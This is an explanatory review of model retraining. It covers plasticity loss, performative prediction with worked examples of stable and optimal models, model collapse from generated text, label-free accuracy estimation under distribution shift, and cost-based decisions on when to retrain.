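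A high learning rate does not always keep an updated model from falling behind. Dohare and colleagues returned to a high rate in every round, used weight decay and varied the training images, but their network still fell behind after the first eight rounds (40 classes). Garg and colleagues stopped at eight rounds, and the main comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues covers a single update, so neither result rules out a decline over longer sequences. Dohare and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network also had to learn new classes in every round, which may degrade a network more than training on more pictures of the same classes.

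Regularization seems to prevent a severe loss of learning ability, but it doesn't guarantee that an updated model will match one trained from scratch. Weight decay kept networks learning through thousands of two-class tasks, where they risked falling to the performance of a linear network. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, warm-started networks with weight decay still did worse than networks trained from scratch. The methods that closed this gap either shrank all the weights between rounds or gave a few units new random weights during training.

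The length of the first round also matters for language models, and replay doesn't remove its effect. Liew and Kato found the same diminishing returns when old text made up a quarter of the second round. It is unknown whether many successive updates would add to this effect. Dohare and colleagues judged a systematic study of plasticity in large language models impossible at the time, because a single training run could cost millions of dollars.

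## Where does retraining lead when the model changes its own data?

In the experiments with warm starts and replay, earlier models had no effect on the next batch of data. A deployed model can influence the data that comes next, as with the bank whose high interest rates make default more likely. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. Both companies then retrain their models on records that earlier predictions helped create.

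Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performative. They worked out when this kind of retraining settles on a single model and how far that model can be from the best one.

### Stable and optimal models

Their theory starts from a distribution map, D. For a model with settings t, D(t) is the distribution of data that would result from deploying it. In ordinary machine learning, D(t) is the same for every t. The definition is so broad that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also counts adversarial attacks, where someone changes an input slightly to get a different answer from a model.

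The ImageNet replications do not test this theory, because people did not take the photographs in response to the classifiers that Recht and colleagues later tested.

Repeated risk minimization is retraining in its simplest form. The developer deploys a model, collects data, fits the best model to those data, deploys that one, and so on:

next t = the model with the lowest average loss on D(t)

Loss measures error, for example as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its deployment produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is judged on the data its own deployment produces.

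A developer can easily check whether a model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether it changes. Checking whether it is optimal is harder, because that depends on the data that models nobody has deployed would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never give a reason to doubt it, even though a better model may exist.

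### A worked example

The following example comes from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers and a story added. A bank's customers fall into two groups of equal size, x = +1 and x = −1. The bank predicts that a customer will default with probability 0.5 + tx, and can choose t. The true probability is

0.5 + (0.1 + 0.3t)x

The 0.1 reflects a difference between the groups that exists regardless of the bank's predictions. The 0.3 measures how strongly those predictions affect default rates, for example through interest rates. If the bank treats everyone alike (t = 0), the default rate is 60% in the first group and 40% in the second.

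The best fit to data collected under model t is 0.1 + 0.3t. Starting from t = 0, repeated retraining gives 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139. These values approach the solution of t = 0.1 + 0.3t, which is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143.

| Model | t | Predicted defaults in group +1 | Actual defaults in group +1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 0.2500 |
| After one round | 0.1 | 60.0% | 63.0% | 0.2340 |
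| After two rounds | 0.13 | 63.0% | 63.9% | 0.2308 |
| After three rounds | 0.139 | 63.9% | 64.2% | 0.2299 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The last row comes from writing the error as a function of t. If the true probability is p, the average squared error is

error = p(1 − p) + (prediction − p)²

The first part is the randomness that remains even when p is known, and the second is the error added by predicting something other than p. Substituting the two formulas above gives 0.25 − 0.2t + 0.4t², which is lowest at t = 0.25.

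The stable model is calibrated, so its predicted default rates match the actual ones. The optimal model overstates the default rate in the first group by 7.5 points, which adds 0.0056 to its error. But its higher prediction raises the true rate from 64.3% to 67.5%. Outcomes become easier to predict as the true rate moves away from 50%, so the random part of the error falls from 0.2296 to 0.2194.

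The optimal model need not be good for the customers. Half of them default under every model in the table, but it has the widest gap between the groups. Someone who cares about the first group might prefer t = 0, even though it has the highest error.

Retraining would move the bank away from the optimal model, t = 0.25, even if the bank started with it. On data collected under that model, the best fit is t = 0.175, which seems to cut the error from 0.2250 to 0.2194, but its error is 0.2273 once the bank deploys it. On data collected under the stable model, the optimal model has an error of 0.2411, which is higher than the stable model's. Choosing a model by its error on a fixed test set therefore leads to the wrong choice if the aim is the lowest error after deployment.

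Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this comparison to separate learning, which is fitting the data as they are now, from steering, which is changing the data so that they are easier to predict. Switching from the stable model to the optimal one loses 0.0115 on learning and gains 0.0161 from steering.

### When retraining settles down

In the example, each round of retraining leaves 30% of the remaining distance to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for a large class of problems, using three quantities:

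- The sensitivity ε is how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. It uses the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- The strong convexity γ says how steeply the loss rises around its lowest point. A high value means that the data tie the best model down firmly.
- The smoothness β is how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, or when the settings do. Despite the name, a low value means a smoother loss.

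If two models are a distance d apart, retraining each on the data it produces gives models at most (εβ/γ) × d apart. When ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below one, so there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining approaches it from any starting point. In the loan example, ε is 0.3 and β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.3.

The condition cannot be loosened in general, because for any ε of γ/β or more, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case where retraining never settles. Retraining can also fail to settle under weak feedback if the loss is not strongly convex. If the loss is linear in t, the best fit is always at one end of the allowed range, and retraining can jump between the two ends forever.

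Retraining may still settle on a particular problem when the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank using real credit records of 18,357 people. In the simulation, people changed three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer to the bank. Retraining settled within a few rounds at low sensitivity and diverged at high sensitivity. A version that takes only one small training step per deployment also settled at low sensitivities, although none of those sensitivities met the theoretical condition for that method.

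They also limit the distance between a stable and an optimal model. Call this distance d. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher than the stable model's by at least (γ/2)d², because the loss curves upwards from its lowest point. Deploying the optimal model moves the data by at most εd. That can lower its loss by at most Lεd, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The optimal model must end up no worse than the stable one, so (γ/2)d² is at most Lεd, and

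d ≤ 2Lε/γ

In the loan example, t can be at most 0.5 if predictions must stay between 0 and 1. L is then 1, and the bound is 0.3. The true distance is 0.107.

### Sudden responses

The theorem requires a small change in the model to cause only a small change in the data. This condition fails when people act on a cutoff. Suppose a service forecasts a road's congestion on a scale from 0 to 1. If the forecast is 0.5 or less, drivers fill the road and the outcome is 1. If it is higher, they stay away and the outcome is 0. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable forecast exists.

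Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that a developer can get around this by choosing at random among several models. If the service fits its forecast to all the outcomes so far, not just the last one, its forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on, approaching 0.5. No single forecast would have done much better on the same outcomes.

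Their theorem makes no assumption about how people respond to the model. Suppose that over T rounds, the total loss of the deployed models exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight by R. Then choosing one of these T models at random for each deployment is stable to within R/T. Many standard training methods keep R small. For squared error, R/T shrinks almost in proportion to 1/T.

This helps explain why ordinary practices, such as keeping old data or taking small steps, often prevent runaway feedback. But it guarantees only stability, so the mixture may still have a much higher error than the optimal model. The methods may also need many deployments, a number that *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) tries to reduce.

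Farina and Perdomo argue that cutoffs are common in practice. For example, schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set value. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of Wisconsin public schools that, by their account, found a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff.

### When a stable model is also the best one

In the loan example, the bank's predictions changed how random the outcomes were. If they had changed only the average outcome, retraining would have led to the optimal model.

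This follows from a model in Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them longer. The average outcome for a video is

s + b × prediction

Here s is the part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality, and b is the strength of the feedback. Now suppose that the random variation around this average has the same variance v for every video and every model. The squared error is then

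error = v + average of (s + b × prediction − prediction)²

No model can change v, so the best a model can do is make the second part zero. If b is not 1, the prediction s/(1 − b) does that, and it is also the stable prediction. Retraining reaches it when b is between −1 and 1, and a model retrained endlessly on data it has influenced then ends up as good as it could be.

The loan example has the same form, with s = 0.1x and b = 0.3, if we measure predictions as differences from 0.5. But its outcomes are yes or no, so their variance is p(1 − p), which changes with the prediction.

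Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove a similar result for a model that is a single forecast or a list of forecasts. The stable and optimal forecasts are the same if deployment shifts only the average outcome, but differ if it also changes the spread. Suppose that when the forecast is t, outcomes have an average of 2 + 0.5t and a standard deviation of 1 + 0.5t, so higher forecasts make outcomes more volatile.

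| Forecast | Average outcome | Standard deviation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable: 4 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Optimal: 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The stable forecast is right on average but has twice the error of the optimal one. In general, its error exceeds the optimal forecast's by a fraction σ²/(1 − m)², where σ and m are the changes in the standard deviation and the average for each unit of t. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the excess from 100% to 4%. Kabra and Patel write that retraining "fails catastrophically" under simple shifts, but their formula gives small losses as well as large ones.

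Their remedy is to penalize large forecasts. Adding 1.5 × t² to the squared error makes retraining settle on 1, the optimal forecast. However, the right penalty depends on σ, m and the other numbers in the example, and someone who knew those could calculate the optimal forecast directly.

They also show that retraining never fully settles if each round uses the same limited number of observations. With 100 observations per round, a standard deviation of 1 and m = 0.5, the forecast keeps varying around the stable value with a variance of about 0.013. Without feedback the variance would be 0.010, so feedback adds a third to the sampling variance here. Using more data in later rounds, or penalising changes from the previous model more and more heavily, removes the variation.

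Retraining can lead to much worse outcomes with other kinds of loss. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem where the stable model has the highest loss of all. Each model is a number t, every data point it produces equals 0.75t, and its loss on a data point z is t²/2 − tz. The best fit to data from model t is 0.75t, so repeated retraining shrinks t towards 0, the stable model. But a model's loss on its own data is t²/2 − 0.75t² = −0.25t², which is highest at 0. (Many values other than 0.75 also work.) The loss is artificial, but the example satisfies the conditions for convergence, so those conditions do not guarantee that retraining converges to a good model.

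### Strong feedback

The convergence theorem applies when the model has only a weak effect on its data, but a platform's ranking may affect clicks more than the quality of the ranked items does. Hardt shows that retraining can still recover the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model.

If display accounts for 90% of a click and quality for 10%, then b = 0.9 and each round of retraining leaves 90% of the distance to the stable model. After about 22 rounds, a tenth of the original distance remains. The predictions eventually become proportional to quality.

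With b = 2, ordinary retraining diverges, because the distance doubles every round. Hardt adds a penalty of δ × prediction² to the squared error, which makes the next prediction

(s + b × prediction) / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With b = 2 and δ = 4, each round cuts the remaining distance to the limit by 60%, and the predictions settle at s/3. The actual outcomes are then s + 2s/3, which is five times the prediction, so the platform ranks its videos correctly but underestimates how long people will watch them.

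In this case, the ranking is more useful than stability in the original sense. Without a penalty, the stable prediction is s/(1 − 2) = −s. If we measure watching time relative to the average, this model gives the best videos the lowest predictions and ranks them last, so few people watch them and the predictions are accurate. With fixed noise, the model is also performatively optimal. A platform that wants people to find good videos should prefer the penalised model, despite its higher error.

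Hardt also proves that rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round works for positive feedback of any strength, though it takes longer when the feedback is strong. The rescaling does no harm if a service only needs to rank items.

The ranking can be wrong when feedback is stronger for some items than for others. Suppose video A has s = 0.10 and b = 2, video B has s = 0.12 and b = 1, and δ is 4. The predictions settle at 0.10/3 = 0.033 for A and 0.12/4 = 0.030 for B, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt proves convergence even with such differences, but the predictions are no longer proportional to quality. Most of his theorems assume unlimited data in every round, though for squared error he also proves convergence when each deployment yields a single observation and the model takes one small training step. He did not test this on a real platform.

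### Anticipating the response

Retraining reacts to changes in the data after they have happened. To find the optimal model, a developer has to predict how the data will change.

Pricing shows the difference. Suppose a shop sells 10 − 1.5p units of a product at price p and can charge at most 5. If it treats last week's sales as fixed, a higher price always seems to bring in more money, so it charges 5. It then sells 2.5 units and takes in 12.5. At a price of 3.33 it would sell 5 units and take in 16.7. The effect of a small price rise on revenue has two parts:

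change in revenue = units sold + p × change in units sold

At a price of 5, the first part is 2.5 and the second is 5 × (−1.5) = −7.5, so the shop should lower its price. Retraining uses only the first part.

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) estimates the missing part from earlier deployments. If the shop sold 4 units at a price of 4 and 2.5 units at a price of 5, it can infer that raising the price by 1 reduces sales by 1.5 units. The paper's method, performative gradient descent, adds this estimate to the usual training step. It found the optimal prices in simulations and reduced a spam filter's loss by about 9% compared with ordinary gradient retraining. In a regression task, it reduced the loss by more than a factor of ten.

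The method requires knowledge of the general form of the data, such as a bell curve whose centre moves with the model. It also requires at least as many past deployments as the model has adjustable settings. Izzo and colleagues consider this practical because many systems are updated every few days. But a model with 100 settings, updated every three days, would first need 300 days of deployments, and neural networks have millions of weights. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), by the same researchers, extends the method to populations that take time to respond.

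Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic estimate the whole distribution map before choosing a model. They assume that each data point is the sum of a part that nobody influences and a part proportional to the model's settings. Their method has two stages:

1. Deploy randomly chosen models, record the data, and use linear regression to estimate how the data move with the settings. Then deploy a model with all settings at zero to collect data without any influence.
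2. Use the estimated response to calculate what data any other model would produce, and choose the model with the lowest loss on its own calculated data.

With d settings, the two-stage method needs on the order of d/Δ observations to get within Δ of the lowest possible loss. General methods that search by trial and error need about d²/Δ². For 10 settings and Δ = 0.01, that is 1,000 observations versus a million, ignoring constant factors. In the simulated bank, the two-stage method needed a few thousand observations, while the trial-and-error method had not fully converged after a million.

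In the loan example, two deployments would be enough. The bank could use t = 0 with some customers and t = 0.5 with others. With about 2,700 customers under each model, it would usually estimate the response, which is 0.3, to within 0.05. If its estimate of the original difference is accurate, it would choose a t between 0.20 and 0.33, where every model has a lower error than the stable one.

Even ordinary retraining can reveal how the data change in response to the model. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough in his setting. In the loan example, the first two retraining steps were 0.1 and 0.03, and dividing the second by the first gives the feedback strength, 0.3. This works only if the response stays the same from round to round and sampling error is small compared with the steps.

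If the bank has only ever used one model, every customer in group +1 received the same prediction, so nobody can tell from its old records how much of the group's default rate the prediction caused and how much was there anyway. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore stress that companies should record their predictions along with the outcomes, and that some randomness in the predictions makes it possible to separate the two effects. However, a bank that deploys random models will turn down some customers for no good reason.

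Another way to model the response is to infer what people gain and lose by changing their behaviour, then derive the distribution map from that. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes methods that do this. These methods usually assume that people respond rationally and know the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that the standard version of this assumption implies sudden jumps in behaviour that often don't match reality. Optimal rules based on it can also place an especially heavy burden on the people who have to adapt.

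There is field evidence that predictions influence behaviour, but it doesn't test these methods. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, a 21% increase on the second-position average of 0.0233. A company that ranks advertisements by predicted clicks can therefore change its own future data. This result doesn't show whether the company could predict the change well enough to do better than retraining, and both Izzo and colleagues and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic tested their methods only on simulated responses.

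A developer who anticipates the response can also choose a different goal. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic suggest that a lender who wants both accurate predictions and a low default rate could add a penalty for data with many defaults. The penalty has no effect on retraining, which treats the data as fixed, so that the penalty is the same for every model.

### Training on model-generated data

Language models can also change their own training data, when text they have written ends up in the training set of a later model. Hardt treats this as another case of retraining with feedback. In his simplest version, each new model learns the probabilities of the next word from a mixture of fresh human text and text written by the previous model. If a share λ comes from the previous model, then

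new error = λ × old error

where the error is the difference between the model's probabilities and those in human text. With 10% fresh text, each round removes 10% of the error, and after 22 rounds only a tenth is left. A small but constant supply of human text is therefore enough to correct earlier mistakes.

Correction is much slower if developers keep all their past training data, because each round's new text is a shrinking share of the pool. If each round adds equal amounts of human and generated text, the error falls roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it to a tenth takes on the order of 100 rounds. If only 10% of each addition is human text, the same reduction takes on the order of ten billion rounds. This may not matter to a developer who starts with a large pool of good text, because there is little error to correct.

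The model in Hardt's calculation stays the same if it is retrained without fresh text. This is too optimistic for real training because the calculation assumes unlimited data. A phrase that appears once in 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 sentences. If the phrase is missing from the next model's training data and that model stops producing it, no later model trained only on generated text can learn it. Hardt cites studies in which repeated training on generated text loses parts of the original distribution in this way, a problem called model collapse. Hardt also cites studies in which fresh or accumulated human data prevent it.

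## Can a loss of accuracy be predicted before a model is used on new data?

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Fashions, medical treatments and news topics differ from year to year, so a model trained on old examples may become less accurate. Its developers can forecast the loss from past changes in accuracy, or estimate it from new, unlabelled examples. Both approaches work well on some kinds of change and fail on others.

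### Testing on later data

Developers often shuffle their labelled examples and set some aside for testing. If the examples date from 2015 to 2025, the training and test sets both cover all those years, so the test score estimates accuracy for that period, not for 2026. The score may be too high even for that period, because the model has trained on examples from the same weeks as the test examples. To measure the effect of time, developers can train on examples from before a cut-off date and test on later ones.

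*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares random splits with splits by time for models that predict clicks on advertisements. One network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above a randomly chosen unclicked one, was 0.757 with a random split and 0.743 with a split by time. The difference varied with the days and the training period, so there is no standard correction for a random split. The split can also affect comparisons between models. In *TabReD* (2024), the lead of XGBoost, a popular method for data in tables, shrank when the test data came from a later period.

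*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) splits five datasets by date to create six tasks. In one task, Yearbook, a model learns to tell male from female students in American school portraits from before 1970 and is tested on later ones.

| Task | Held-out data from the training years | Later data | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 18.5 |
| Deaths in hospital (AUC × 100) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
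| Readmission to hospital | 73.0% | 61.3% | 11.7 |
| Topics of news headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% | 9.0 |
| Subjects of scientific papers | 53.8% | 45.9% | 7.8 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 4.0 |

The losses in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores, while the paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%. Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which accuracy fell substantially, so these losses are not typical of all data. None of the 13 training methods they compared was consistently better than ordinary training.

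A more recent comparison suggests that the most accurate models can also lose the most accuracy. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) retrained models on Yearbook with successive cut-off years. The best convolutional networks fell from about 93% on the training years to 79% on later ones. A small network whose design doesn't account for image layout lost only 7 points, from 69% to 62%, but was still much less accurate on the later years. Pretrained networks with fixed weights lost 8 to 10 points.

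A model may score lower on later data because it is out of date or, as *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out, because the later examples are harder. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) controlled for difficulty by training a separate small language model on each year's web text, then comparing each model with the one trained on the test year, using the same test text for both. Models did worse the further their training year was from the test year, and the decline was greater for text from after the training year than for text from before it.

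### Forecasting from past scores

Thomas and colleagues also tested how well past scores predict future ones, using 19 open language models and 12 datasets with dated examples. Benchmarks usually average scores over all dates. Using only the latest year's score instead reduced the average forecasting error by about a third, and using only the latest month's reduced it by about a fifth. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the reduction was 45%. Standard forecasting methods improved the monthly predictions further.

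Whether accuracy rises or falls on newer data depends on the task. As the test data became more recent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models got worse at predicting which papers a scientific article cites, but better at answering questions about the news. To predict the change, a developer therefore needs past scores on the same task, and even those won't reveal a sudden change in advance.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

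New examples usually arrive long before anyone labels them. A classifier gives each answer a confidence, such as 0.9 for "cat", and the simplest estimate of its accuracy is its average confidence. But even if average confidence matches accuracy on old data, it often doesn't on new data.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC):

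1. Run the model on labelled old examples that it did not train on, and calculate its error rate.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the share of these examples below it equals the error rate.
3. Run the model on the unlabelled new examples. The share below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

Here is an invented case with ten old and ten new examples, each sorted by confidence.

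| Old example: confidence | Model's answer | New example: confidence | Position relative to 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.98 | above |
| 0.97 | right | 0.94 | above |
| 0.95 | right | 0.90 | above |
| 0.92 | right | 0.83 | above |
| 0.88 | right | 0.71 | above |
| 0.81 | wrong | 0.64 | above |
| 0.74 | right | 0.60 | below |
| 0.66 | right | 0.55 | below |
| 0.58 | right | 0.47 | below |
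| 0.45 | wrong | 0.39 | below |

The model gets two old examples wrong, so the threshold is set at 0.62, which has two old examples below it. Four new examples are below 0.62, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Average confidence, which is 0.80 on the old examples and 0.70 on the new ones, would have given 70%. One of the old examples below the threshold is right and one above it is wrong, so the threshold doesn't identify the mistakes. For the estimate to be accurate, these two kinds of exception only have to balance out on the new data, as they do on the old. In practice, the method also requires far more than ten examples.

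On natural ImageNet shifts, such as ImageNetV2, Garg and colleagues got their best results with a score based on the model's confidence in every category. They first rescaled the confidences to match accuracy on old data. For one network, the estimates were wrong by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 points when average confidence was used as the estimate. Models typically lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so an error of 0.8 points is small enough for the estimates to be useful. On artificially blurred or corrupted ImageNet pictures, the average error was 4.9 points with the rescaling and 2.6 without it.

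ATC did much worse when the new data contained unfamiliar kinds of things from familiar categories, such as breeds of dog that the model hadn't been trained on. Its average error on four such datasets ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, although the other methods tested did even worse.

Garg and colleagues also studied a simple mathematical case with one reliable feature and one misleading feature. ATC estimates accuracy exactly if the only change is how often the misleading feature points to the wrong answer. If the values of the reliable feature also move closer to the boundary between the classes, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

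### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Models' accuracy on new data often has a straight-line relationship with their accuracy on old data. Developers could use that line to predict how a model will do on new data, but fitting it normally takes labelled new data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line without labels for the new data.

They took pairs of neural networks and measured how often the two gave the same answer, which requires no labels. When accuracies on old and new data followed a line, so did these rates of agreement, and the two lines were nearly the same. For ImageNetV2, on the probit scale, they are

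accuracy: new = 0.946 × old − 0.309

agreement: new = 0.972 × old − 0.274

A developer can fit the agreement line and use it in place of the accuracy line. A model with 76% accuracy on the old images has a probit score of 0.706. The agreement line gives 0.972 × 0.706 − 0.274 = 0.412, or 66.0% accuracy on the new images. The accuracy line gives 64.0%, so the estimate is about two points too high.

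A refined version, which needs at least three models, also uses how often the model in question agrees with each of the others on the new data. This table compares the average errors of the refined version and ATC, in points.

| New data | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Re-collected CIFAR-10 images | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images from later years | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 |
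| Wildlife cameras in new places | 5.0 | 12.1 |

A developer can partly check the agreement method's estimate by seeing whether the rates of agreement fall close to a straight line. For the tissue samples and the wildlife cameras they were far from one, which is a reason not to trust the estimate. The check can miss problems, because models that all make the same new mistake still agree with one another. The two lines also seem to match only for neural networks. Baek and colleagues found no such match for older methods such as nearest neighbours.

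Developers who have only one model can estimate its loss of accuracy by comparing versions saved during its training. For a ResNet-50 tested on ImageNetV2, these estimates were off by an average of 3.6 points.

### How newer methods compare

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy was above 0.7. Agreement was effective on 20 datasets and ATC on 19, the two highest counts. A newer method, which compares the model's predicted labels with the mix of labels in the old data, was effective on 18.

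On ImageNetV2, both ATC and agreement had rank correlations above 0.99. On the tissue samples, the correlations were 0.30 for ATC and −0.64 for agreement, so choosing the model with the highest estimate could have meant choosing one of the worst. Rank correlation measures only the order of the models, so a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by ten points would still get a 1.

Nearly all the methods failed when the test covered only a group for which a common shortcut gives the wrong answer. In one dataset of faces, most of the blond people in the training photographs are women, so models trained on it tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. A method based on confidence would count many of these mistakes as correct answers.

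Newer methods improve predictions in particular cases. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests a method that uses the mix of labels in the training data. The method was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the predicted labels, and most of its errors were below ten points. *ODD* (2025) instead estimates a lower limit on accuracy. It trains a second model to agree with the original on old data but disagree on new data, then calculates the limit from how much they disagree.

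### Why no method works for every change

Suppose a spam filter marks every message with a link as spam. In the old data, half of the messages are spam. Links appear in 90% of spam and 30% of ordinary messages, so the filter is right 80% of the time. Overall, 60% of the old messages contain a link, compared with 75% of the new, unlabelled messages. The filter's accuracy on the new messages depends on why links have become more common.

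| What changed | Accuracy on the new messages |
|---|---|
| Links became more common, but a message with a link is as likely to be spam as before, and so is one without | 78% |
| Spam rose to 75% of messages, but spam and ordinary messages contain links as often as before | 85% |
| Ordinary messages now always contain a link, and spam never does | 0% |

The unlabelled messages and the filter's answers are the same in all three cases, so any method that uses only these and the old data must give the same estimate in each. That estimate is wrong in at least two of the cases, and collecting more unlabelled messages would not help.

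Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined only if the assumptions about the change also determine how likely each label is for each new input. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods commonly assume that inputs may become more or less common while the relation between input and label stays the same (the first row of the table). This assumption may be reasonable when the camera changes, but not when spammers change their tactics.

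The estimates can still be useful despite this result, because ATC and agreement are accurate on many real shifts. But checking whether their assumptions hold requires labelled examples from the new data. A few hundred may be enough. With 400 randomly chosen examples and an accuracy of about 80%, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

### Whether to label, retrain or wait

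A predicted loss of accuracy is a reason to retrain only if the mistakes avoided are worth more than the retraining. Suppose a company's model had 90% accuracy when it was deployed and will make another 100,000 predictions before its next planned replacement. Each mistake costs $0.20, retraining costs $2,000, and the company expects it to restore 90% accuracy. The break-even loss is

2,000 / (0.20 × 100,000) = 0.10

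If the loss is smaller than ten points, the company should leave the model alone.

Now suppose that estimates from unlabelled data differ, and the company thinks accuracy is equally likely to be 86% or 70%. Retraining would avoid 4,000 mistakes if accuracy is 86% and 20,000 if it is 70%. The company could also pay $200 to label 400 new examples, which would almost certainly show which accuracy is correct. The table gives the gain from each choice, compared with doing nothing.

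| Choice | If accuracy is 86% | If accuracy is 70% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Retrain now | −$1,200 | +$2,000 | +$400 |
| Label 400 examples, then retrain only if accuracy is 70% | −$200 | +$1,800 | +$800 |

Labelling first is the best choice here, and would be at any price below $600. Labelling is worth paying for only because the result could change the decision about retraining. The company could decide without labels if retraining cost $500, since retraining would be worthwhile in both cases, or if it cost $5,000, since it would be worthwhile in neither.

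The weakest assumption is that retraining will restore the lost accuracy. If the new examples are harder, a retrained model may do little better than the old one, as happened when Recht and colleagues added new images to the CIFAR-10 training set. The company could check this by retraining a trial version on some of the labelled new examples and comparing it with the old model on the rest. This trial might need many more than 400 examples, and it would not be worthwhile if training were the main expense.

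Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, extend this kind of calculation to many periods. If retraining costs c, each mistake costs e and the model makes N predictions per period, they define α = c/(eN). The total cost is then

eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods)

If we treat the time until replacement as one period, α for the company above is the break-even loss of 0.10. If a retrained model stays in use for several periods, a smaller loss can justify retraining, because the benefit lasts longer.

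They also derive a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Let L be the most that training on one newer batch of data can change the error rate in any period. Over T periods, the best schedule includes at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With T = 8, α = 0.9 and L = 0.01, the limit is below zero, so the model should never be retrained.

One of their tests used a model that predicts whether electricity prices in an Australian state will rise or fall. They calculated the best retraining schedule using the true future error rates, which no company would have. Their own forecasting method, also in the table, predicts error rates from earlier models' results and retrains when retraining seems likely to lower the total cost. The alarm retrains whenever a statistical test detects a change in the data. Costs are in units of eN.

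| Schedule | Retrainings if α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings if α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
| Forecasting method | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Alarm | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |

The alarm responds to changes in the data, not to the cost of retraining, so it retrains equally often whether retraining is cheap or expensive. In this test, it retrained too often when retraining was expensive and too seldom when it was cheap. Across a range of retraining costs, the forecasting method had the lowest total cost of the practical methods on six of seven datasets, two of them artificial. On the seventh, a flight-delay dataset, an earlier method that also takes cost into account did slightly better.
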